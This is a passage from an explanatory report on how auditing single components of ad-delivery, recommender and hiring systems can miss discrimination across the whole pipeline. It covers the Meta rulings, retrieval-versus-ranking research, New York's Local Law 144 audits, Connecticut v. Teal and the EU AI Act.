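In the Dutch and French cases, the complainants had to produce facts that suggested discrimination. Once the Dutch Institute accepted those facts, Meta had to rebut them with an explanation. This arrangement suits ad delivery because outsiders can measure an ad's audience, but only the platform can examine the predictions and bids that produced it. Because a finding of discrimination can then rest partly on the platform's failure to explain itself, the Dutch and French rulings are better evidence of what Meta must be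 able to show than of how its algorithm works.

In Washington, the judge had to assume that the center's factual allegations were true and draw reasonable inferences in its favor. Under that standard, a case can continue even if success looks "very remote and unlikely". The judge therefore did not find that Meta steered any ads by race. The paired college ads ruled out more alternative explanations than Global Witness's tests did, but the judge did not have to weigh them as evidence.

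In all three cases, being shown an ad counts as valuable in itself, so people can be harmed before they apply for anything. The Dutch Institute viewed showing an ad as a service, and the French authority viewed not seeing a job ad as a lost opportunity. The center argues that Facebook and Instagram users give Meta their personal data in return for personalized ads, including ads for opportunities they would not have known to look for. Judge Williams accepted this as a sufficient basis for a claim.

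Meta objected that the complaint gave no facts on how many Black users in the District had received for-profit college ads, or had attended those colleges and fared worse as a result. The judge treated this as a merits question, which she did not have to decide. The objection may be harder for the center to answer at trial, because Imana and colleagues showed their ads to voters from North Carolina. The center would need to connect those results to users in Washington, perhaps with Meta's own delivery records. Meta could still dispute the study or try to justify any disparity. The judge gave Meta until August 14, 2025, to answer the complaint.

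## Search and recommendation systems that select candidates before ranking them

Like Meta's ad system, many large search engines, online shops and social feeds select candidates before ranking them. A retrieval stage picks hundreds or thousands of items from everything available, a ranking stage orders them, and users see the top of the list. An audit that covers ranking but not retrieval is a component audit.

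### Why there are two models

These systems select candidates before ranking them mainly for speed. If an accurate model needs a tenth of a millisecond to score one item, scoring ten million items for one visitor would take about 17 minutes, while scoring a thousand would take a tenth of a second.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021) describe a common solution in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*. A retrieval model that needs little computation represents the user and each item as lists of numbers. It multiplies the user's list by each item's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The items with the highest totals become candidates. The platform can compute the items' lists in advance. The ranker usually considers the features of the user and the item together, so it must run during the visit, and every extra candidate adds computation.

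Engineers also train the two models for different goals. A good retrieval model's candidates include the item the user will choose, and its position among them matters little. The ranker has to get the top of the list right, usually by predicting what the user will do. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that X's system gathers about 1,700 posts for a user's For You timeline and then predicts how the user will engage with each. The system combines these predictions into a score using weights, which the company can change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Neither model's goal includes equal treatment of the people whose posts, products or résumés it handles.

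### How position turns into exposure

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, represent this with a standard discount:

exposure at position j = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

An item ranked first gets an exposure of 1, an item ranked third gets a half, and an item ranked seventh gets a third. In one example, a website ranks six applicants for a software job. A relevance of 0.80 means that 80% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant.

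| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (The paper puts the shortfall at 30%, but its formula gives 45%.)

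Equalizing the exposure would make the list only slightly less useful to employers. No single order equalizes it, because the group in first place gets more than half of the total, so Singh and Joachims alternate between two orders. In a nearly identical version of the example, alternating lowered a standard measure of the list's usefulness by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031.

### What an audit of the ranker misses

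The exposure formula applies only to candidates who reach the ranker. Suppose a recruiter's search could find 100 relevant candidates in each of two groups. Retrieval returns 90 from group A and 60 from group B, and the ranker shows a third of those retrieved from each group.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant candidates | 100 | 100 | |
| Retrieved | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 0.67 |
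| Shown, of those retrieved | 30 (33%) | 20 (33%) | 1.0 |
| Shown, of all relevant | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) | 0.67 |

An auditor who starts from the 150 retrieved people will find an impact ratio of 1.0 for the ranker. Measuring exposure would also miss the problem if the ranker spread both groups evenly down the list, because their average exposure would match and the calculation would leave out the 40 people missing from group B.

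Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, warn that retrieval can produce an "irrecoverably unfair" set of candidates, with too few relevant ones from a group for any ranker to correct the unfairness. They add that fair ranking methods typically aim to match each group's share of the candidates they receive. Group A makes up 60% of the people retrieved here, so a list that is 60% group A would count as fair under such a method.

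Wang and Joachims's remedy is to decide separately how many candidates to retrieve from each group. Their rule adds a group's highest-scoring items until there is statistical confidence that they include enough relevant ones. If the retrieval model is less accurate for one group, the rule retrieves more of that group's items, which slows down the ranker. Wang and Joachims tested this on a Microsoft web-search dataset with 30,000 queries. When they made the retrieval model less accurate for one group, only the two versions of their rule always found enough relevant items from that group.

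Outsiders can rarely check what a platform's retrieval stage leaves out, and even published code may not be enough. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backward from the timeline and found 13 places where the running system depended on something missing from the release. For example, the code sets a multiplier of 0.75 for the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but X can override it in the live system.

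### When good parts make a poor system

Hron and colleagues split a system's total loss between its two stages:

total loss = (best item available − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

The first bracket is the retrieval stage's share of the loss, and the second is the ranker's. In their simulations with Amazon product data, most of the loss came from retrieval when only a few retrieval models supplied candidates. As they added more retrieval models, the ranker's share grew. Even random retrieval can look adequate if it supplies enough candidates. When a tenth of the items are good choices, ten random picks include at least one about 65% of the time, and an accurate ranker will find it.

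They also proved that retrieval models trained separately can keep making the same mistake however much data they receive. In one of their examples, a retrieval model chooses between item B, worth 0.5, and item C, worth 1, while a second model always proposes item A, worth 0.25. The first model can use only some of the items' features, and on those features A is the exact opposite of C. When trained on all three items, it estimates C's value as (1 − 0.25) ÷ 2, or 0.375. It therefore proposes B, and the ranker never receives C, the best item.

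Training the model only on its own items, B and C, would solve this problem, but Hron and colleagues constructed another case in which that approach fails and training on all items works. Their study measured recommendation quality, not fairness to groups. Still, a seller whose product was item C would lose sales because of a retrieval error that no test of the ranker could detect.

The ranking stage can itself contain several models. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bookshop that multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the predicted rating.

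| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Sorting by either prediction alone puts one book from each group in the top two. Sorting by the product of the two predictions puts both white authors' books there. The non-white authors' books each score very high on one prediction and low on the other, and multiplication ranks books with two middling scores higher.

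The researchers, who worked at Google, then studied a live recommender that combined three predictions. They measured how often it ranked an item the user clicked above an item from the other group that the user didn't click. It did so 74% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 59% when it came from the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. In a simulation, correcting any one prediction to treat the groups alike left a gap of 7 to 13 points, while correcting all three left about 2 points. When the researchers retrained the models to correct all three, the gap was 1.3 points.

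This is good evidence that repairing each part can sometimes repair the whole, although the researchers showed that this isn't guaranteed. In their system, the predictions tended to rise and fall together, unlike those in the bookshop example. The experiment covered only the scores used for ranking, so it does not show that correcting a ranker would make up for skewed retrieval.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

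Recent experiments show that testing one stage can mislead in several ways. In the clearest case, training improves the top of the list but makes the selection of candidates below it worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, studied recommenders built on language models, which generate codes for the items a user might want next. Platforms often use these models for retrieval, passing on about 100 candidates at Pinterest and up to 1,500 at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Developers often tune them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, but mostly report the effect on the first ten results.

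The researchers ranked every item in five Amazon product catalogs before and after this tuning. These are the results for office products:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the top 10 (NDCG@10) | 11.59% | 12.55% |
| User's next item is in the top 50 | 25.73% | 24.22% |
| User's next item is in the top 500 | 52.84% | 47.69% |

A test of the top ten would have shown only an improvement, but 22% of the correct items previously in the top 500 had dropped out. The top-500 score fell in all five catalogs, though the drop was much smaller in the other four, ranging from 0.04 percentage points for toys to 1.51 for industrial products.

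The loss came from how training treats items that the user has no record of choosing. For each user, the model proposes 16 items. If the user's recorded next item is among them, training rewards the model for that item and penalizes it for the other 15. Those 15 are often sensible suggestions that similar users chose. Printer ink might suit thousands of people but be the recorded choice of only a few, so the penalties accumulate. Chen and colleagues added a training term that preserves the earlier order of items outside the 16. For office products, this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost from the top 500 and kept the gain at the top of the list.

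Some companies have tried to remove the divide between retrieval and ranking. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, replaced its series of models with a single one, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) puts the operating cost at 10.6% of that of a traditional pipeline. But Chen and colleagues point out that the system worked best when it generated 512 candidates and a separate model chose among them. Showing the first model's top results raised time spent in the app by 0.01%, while adding the second model raised it by 0.54%. A pipeline described as a single model may therefore still have a stage that excludes items before another stage ranks them.

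Chen and colleagues measured lost items but did not compare groups. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang tested group fairness in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026), using six rankers on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each ranker reordered the top 500 articles from an earlier search. The fairness score compared the exposure of groups, such as articles about different regions, with a target based on the relevant articles and the world's population. Better ranking made the results more relevant but not fairer. Relevance scores ranged from 0.247 to 1.000, while fairness scores stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect.

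A ranker can't add groups that are missing from the 500 articles, and the researchers offer this as one explanation for the low scores. Their experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. The initial searches all had similar fairness scores too, so the study could not show whether a more diverse set of candidates would have led to a fairer ranking.

In a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, skew can change direction between stages. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked such a system questions for which a named man and a named woman were both correct answers. The system retrieved 30 documents, a ranker chose five, and a language model answered. The researchers counted how often the model wrongly named only the man or only the woman.

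On eight of nine topics, the woman's article was more likely than the man's to rank in the top five, but the final answers favored the man on four of the nine. An auditor who checked only the documents would have predicted the wrong direction for some topics. Averaging across topics can also hide bias. For five topics the researchers plotted, the average gap was only −0.0004 because topics that favored men canceled out those that favored women. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, was 0.0175, or almost two percentage points.

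To find where such a skew begins, *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) applies the same measure of bias to the document collection, the retrieved documents, the language model without documents, and the whole system. This does not fully isolate the effect of retrieval, because the retrieved documents also reflect any bias in the collection.

Retrieval is not always the main cause of concentrated recommendations. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) found that both stages contributed in a test on 500 users about whom the system knew little. The candidate stage put only four different items in first place. The ranker cut this to three and gave one item to 49% of users.

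### Items that leave no data

Retrieval errors can persist because recommenders learn from users' reactions to the items they show. If a model underrates a new seller's lamp and never retrieves it, nobody can click on it. The next model trains on records with no clicks on the lamp, so it has no evidence for retrieving the lamp either. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how this feedback makes later models recommend items similar to past recommendations and favor popular items too heavily. An item can also look worse than it is because the system usually shows it beside popular alternatives.

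Engineers can correct for unequal exposure if every item had some chance of being seen. They divide each item's clicks by that chance, so 30 clicks on an item that a tenth of users saw count as 300. If the chance was zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and no statistical method can recover what users would have done. Wang and Joachims therefore have to assume that every item their rule considers had some chance of being seen.

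A lack of clicks is also weak evidence that a page is irrelevant. In the Microsoft dataset, Wang and Joachims separated clicked pages from pages with no recorded clicks. According to the dataset's relevance labels, the average query had 6.16 relevant pages in the clicked group and 13.99 in the unclicked group. The unclicked group may have been larger, but a system that learned only from clicks would have had no evidence for more than two-thirds of the relevant pages.

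The main remedy is random exploration, which means occasionally showing items the system wouldn't have chosen. This has to happen at retrieval, because shuffling the retrieved candidates produces no data on items that weren't retrieved. The drawback is that many of these recommendations will be poor. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) measures this drawback by the number of recommendations used for learning.

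That number can be large. Suppose users click on an item 2% of the times they see it. After 100 showings, there is still a 13% chance that nobody has clicked on it. Showing each of a million items 100 times would take 100 million recommendations. A platform that made 100 million recommendations a day and used 1% of them for exploration would need 100 days. An auditor could use far fewer recommendations, because comparing two groups of items requires only a random sample from each.

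Exploration has had mixed results on platforms. In live experiments, *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) linked it to a larger pool of discoverable content, and linked that growth to long-term satisfaction. But *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving unfamiliar items more exposure failed on Taobao. The ranker overestimated items it had little information about, so the extra exposure didn't increase discovery and risked reducing engagement. Taobao now reuses items that the ranker scored highly but that were never shown. This is safer, but it can't reveal items that retrieval never passed to the ranker.

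A system can also adjust for past exposure during retrieval. *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack* (2025) reports that, in live tests on a video platform, this increased the number of different items retrieved by 25% and reduced over-recommended content by 40% without lowering engagement. Those figures measure variety, so they don't show whether the added videos came from creators the system had neglected.

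### When relevance explains the gap

If unequal exposure reflects what users want, forcing equal exposure can make results much worse. Singh and Joachims consider a second set of six applicants, in which one group's relevance is about 0.8 and the other's is about 0.02. Equal exposure would put an unsuitable person in roughly every second position on the list.

They therefore also propose making exposure proportional to relevance. *Fairness in Ranking*, a 2021 survey, describes this as giving items the exposure they "deserve". The original ranking of six applicants also fails this test. The men are on average 1.04 times as relevant as the women but get 1.82 times the exposure. The difference in relevance justifies only a small gap in exposure, and most of the rest comes from the steep drop in attention down the list.

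The relevance scores may also be biased. Singh and Joachims note that the women's 0.03 disadvantage could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women. If a platform estimates relevance from clicks, some items may score low only because they received little exposure.

In the retrieval example, each group had 100 relevant candidates, so a difference in relevance cannot explain why retrieval returned 90 from group A and only 60 from group B. But if the groups had contained only 90 and 60 relevant people, the same results would have included all of them. The ranker's data would look the same in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor would have to judge a sample of the people retrieval left out.

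## Hiring audits in New York and the older US rule on the whole selection process

New York City requires audits of hiring software, but the audits cover only people who have applied for a job. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial hiring tools.

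The New York law requires an audit of one component. US federal guidelines from 1978 start with the result of the whole selection process and usually call for examining its parts only if that result is bad. That approach can also miss harm, as the Supreme Court recognized in 1982.

### Job ads fall outside the New York law

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives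 a résumé score 40% of the weight and a work sample 60% therefore needs no audit, but would need one if it reversed the weights.

The law covers decisions "to screen candidates for employment or employees for promotion", and the city's rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, adds that the law doesn't apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications. None of these texts mentions ad delivery, but someone scrolling past a job ad has not applied, so the law doesn't require an audit of the software that decides whether to show the ad. Only employers and employment agencies must arrange audits, not software vendors or ad platforms.

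### An impact-ratio table made of applicants

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* includes this example of a tool that screens résumés:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
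| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |

The table includes only people the tool assessed. If skewed ad delivery had hidden the job from half of the women in the table, about 590 women would have applied and the tool would have selected 277 of them. The impact ratio would still be 0.98, although 278 fewer women would have moved forward.

For a tool that scores people, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

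The auditor must normally use records of real applicants, which can come from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different types of job. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP sets no standards. The auditor can't infer anyone's race or sex and leaves people out of the ratios if that information is missing. Researchers who study ad delivery, by contrast, often do infer it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave many other choices to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

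An auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, when applicants are broken down by both sex and race, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 out of 17 of them. They make up less than 1% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio, though the published summary would still have to give how many applied and their selection rate.

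Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose race or sex was unknown and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

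Local Law 144 penalizes missing audits and notices with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool, whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits in the fall of 2023 as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Among 391 employers, the team confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The share with a posted audit was only slightly higher among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 of which had posted one.

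These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell whether an employer without an audit has complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the team, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it doesn't represent all employers in the city.

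The published audits were mostly favorable, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers may have withheld worse results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though they don't know why.

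### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' figure, which sounds much better, because the two studies counted different things. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

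Missing information makes even the favorable ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing information belonged to the same group:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

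In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 27% (170 of 640), and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

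Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores couldn't show how the tool treats anyone. Gerchick and colleagues also argue that testing a hiring tool in isolation is incomplete, because applicants often pass through several connected tools and human decisions.

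### How pooling hides a gap

Combining data from many jobs can hide a disparity even when every record is accurate. If a tool recommended only men for one job and only women for another, the combined ratio could be a perfect 1.0.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job compared their play with that of current employees. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90 that would not have concerned an auditor who pooled the data.

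The researchers then examined each job individually if at least 30 applicants from the group had reported their race. Of the 772 jobs with enough Black applicants, about 82, or 10.6%, had a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 after a correction for the large number of tests. Those jobs received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the true number of such jobs may be higher. The study didn't measure how well applicants would have done the work, so it can't show whether the disparities were unlawful.

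It also found a harm that no audit of a single employer's pipeline could detect. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none of them, a higher share than if the models' decisions had been independent. Every model used data from the same 12 games, and some employers shared a model, so an applicant who failed at one company was more likely to fail at the next.

### How the city checked compliance

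The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies' compliance and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of these test calls never reached DCWP.

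That is a serious failure because the department relied on complaints to find violations. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also expect stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and so stands to gain from it. But stricter enforcement would not extend the audits to people who never applied.

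### The 1978 guidelines start with the final result

DCWP says its calculations are consistent with section 4 of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. That section also contains the four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.8 threshold. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

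The rule alone doesn't determine whether an employer has discriminated. A gap larger than the rule allows may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small. If the tool in the city's example had selected one more Native American woman, that group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. A gap within the rule's limit can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying.

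Local Law 144 and the Guidelines use the same arithmetic at different points. The Guidelines first apply it to the total selection process for a job. If the total process shows adverse impact, the employer should examine each component. Otherwise, the agencies usually will not expect the employer to examine the components or act on any one of them. One exception is a requirement that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs.

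Starting with the whole selection process can catch small gaps that multiply across stages, which an auditor of any single stage would miss. It also spares employers from defending every test when the people they hire reflect the people who applied.

But the "total" process still begins with applicants. The Guidelines state that recruitment practices are not selection procedures, so an employer could meet the four-fifths rule for the whole process even if its job ad had reached 2,000 men and 500 women. Only the provision on discouraging applicants covers anything earlier, and it concerns the employer's own actions.

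### When the applicants are already a filtered group

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a year before the Guidelines, the Supreme Court considered people missing from the applicant pool. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson applied but weighed too little. Her evidence of discrimination was national height and weight data, under which the two requirements together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men.

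Alabama argued that she should have compared the men and women who had applied. The Court disagreed, because women who knew they were too short or too light might never have applied. If only women who are tall and heavy enough apply, a comparison of applicants will make it look as if the requirements exclude no women.

Justice Byron White objected that the general population was a poor substitute for the missing applicants. He doubted that women were as large a share of the people interested in guarding Alabama's prisons as of the population. The same difficulty arises with ad delivery, where an auditor who looks beyond the applicants must decide who else could have applied.

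The majority answered that Alabama could have offered better figures if it had any. The Court ruled against the height and weight requirements but let the state bar women from some guard jobs in its maximum-security prisons for men.

*Dothard* supports looking beyond applicants, but it doesn't make an employer liable for an ad platform's choices. Alabama's requirements discouraged women who knew about them, while a woman who never sees a job ad doesn't know there is anything to apply for. In both situations, the records of applicants leave out the people who lost the opportunity.

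### Connecticut v. Teal: a good total and a bad first test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the promotion process as a whole favored Black candidates, although its first stage had harmed them. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency were provisional supervisors. To keep the job permanently, they first had to pass a written test. All four failed, which ended their chances regardless of their record on the job.

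They sued in 1979, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and wasn't related to the work. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from among those who had passed. It considered their past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and used an affirmative action program to promote a significant number of minority candidates.

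| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule because the Black pass rate was only 0.68 times the white pass rate. But Black candidates who passed were about two and a half times as likely to win promotion as white candidates who passed. Over the whole process, the Black promotion rate was 1.7 times the white rate. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

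The Supreme Court rejected the defense by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, which protects "any individual" from practices that limit employment opportunities. The test had denied Teal and the others the chance to compete for promotion, and promoting 11 other Black employees did not restore it. The state could still defend the test by proving that it measured something the job required, but not by citing the final promotion figures.

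Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused two kinds of claim. Teal had no evidence that anyone had treated her differently because of her race. Her case depended on pass rates for Black and white candidates as groups, so Powell thought the state should be able to answer with promotion rates for the same groups. He also warned that employers might give up testing or turn to quotas to avoid lawsuits.

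Powell was right that the evidence concerned groups, but pass rates also help show whether a particular barrier excludes people unfairly. A person stopped by that barrier gains nothing from a correction at a later stage. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 of them would have reached the second stage instead of 26, a difference of about 12 people that the promotion totals do not show.

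*Teal* therefore limits what an end-to-end figure can establish. An auditor who saw only the bottom row of the table would have found no disadvantage for Black candidates, and one who examined only the test would have missed the state's later correction. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies could still consider the total when deciding whether to act, but employers could not use it as a defense in court. Congress strengthened the focus on components in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis.

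### Equal hiring and unequal shortlists in Barcelona

A recent audit in Spain found a similar pattern in a process that used software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the results and send employers a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

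Women made up 51.5% of the candidates registered and 49.8% of those hired. That implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less even when Galdón-Clavell separated them by the kind of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
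| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

The gap was also not significant for jobs paying less than €15,000. Women therefore fared worst in full-time and better-paid work, which the overall hiring figure did not show.

The audit can't determine whether TalentClue, the staff or differences between candidates caused the gaps. It had no data on skills or experience, 24% of the records didn't include gender, and the agency didn't record which search terms its staff used or which candidates the platform left out. The equal hiring figure is also uncertain, because the agency didn't systematically collect employers' final decisions.

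New York's audit calculation applies to the stage where a tool screens people, so it would have covered the shortlists if TalentClue met the law's definition. Galdón-Clavell is therefore not quite right that an audit like New York's would have examined only the overall hiring rates and found the system fair. However, the required ratios would have combined all salaries and contract types, so the audit could still have missed where the gaps were.

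Galdón-Clavell found the most extreme difference by comparing the candidates with Barcelona's labor force. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workers but were absent from the agency's data. They may not have registered, the process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data set. Selection rates calculated from these records could not have revealed their absence.

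### What remains of the US rules

Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, which challenge practices for their effects, in court under Title VII. The 1991 act wrote these claims into the statute, so a president can't repeal them by order. *Teal* also remains a precedent. But in 2025 the federal government became less willing to enforce this part of the law.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo obtained by the Associated Press. A worker with such a complaint now has to rely mainly on a private lawsuit or state and local law.

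The Guidelines themselves may be withdrawn next. According to the law firm Seyfarth, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas cited a recent Justice Department opinion about them at a commission meeting in July 2026 and indicated that the commission expected to address the issue in a future proposal. The Guidelines had therefore not yet been withdrawn, but the agencies that wrote them can no longer be counted on to use them.

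At that meeting, the commission also voted 2–1 to end a 60-year-old requirement that employers report the makeup of their workforces (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule*). Seyfarth notes that the vote did not itself rescind the report. If the report is rescinded, New York will have a drafting problem, because Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the federal form used for the report.

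### Job advertising on the EU's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act covers an earlier stage of hiring than the New York law does. One entry in its list of high-risk uses includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", to filter applications and to evaluate candidates. A tool therefore doesn't fall outside the act just because it is used before anyone applies.

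It is less clear whether the entry covers a general ad platform. The act classifies a system partly by its intended use, which depends on how the provider describes it. The entry easily covers software sold to recruiters for targeting job ads. Meta could argue that its delivery system is intended for all ads, even though it also chooses who sees job ads. A regulator could reply that a platform with a special category for job ads is clearly intended to deliver them.

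The requirements for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. They include risk management, human oversight and monitoring after a system is in use. The act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

Even then, the act will not require an end-to-end evaluation of hiring. Its duties apply to each AI system, although the company that provides a system must monitor it, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. But, as Galdón-Clavell points out, the organization that uses the system produces much of the data needed for this monitoring. For the warehouse job, the vendor of the screening software would need the employer's records to learn who was hired, and the ad platform's records to learn who never had a chance to apply.

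## Proofs that fair components can form an unfair system

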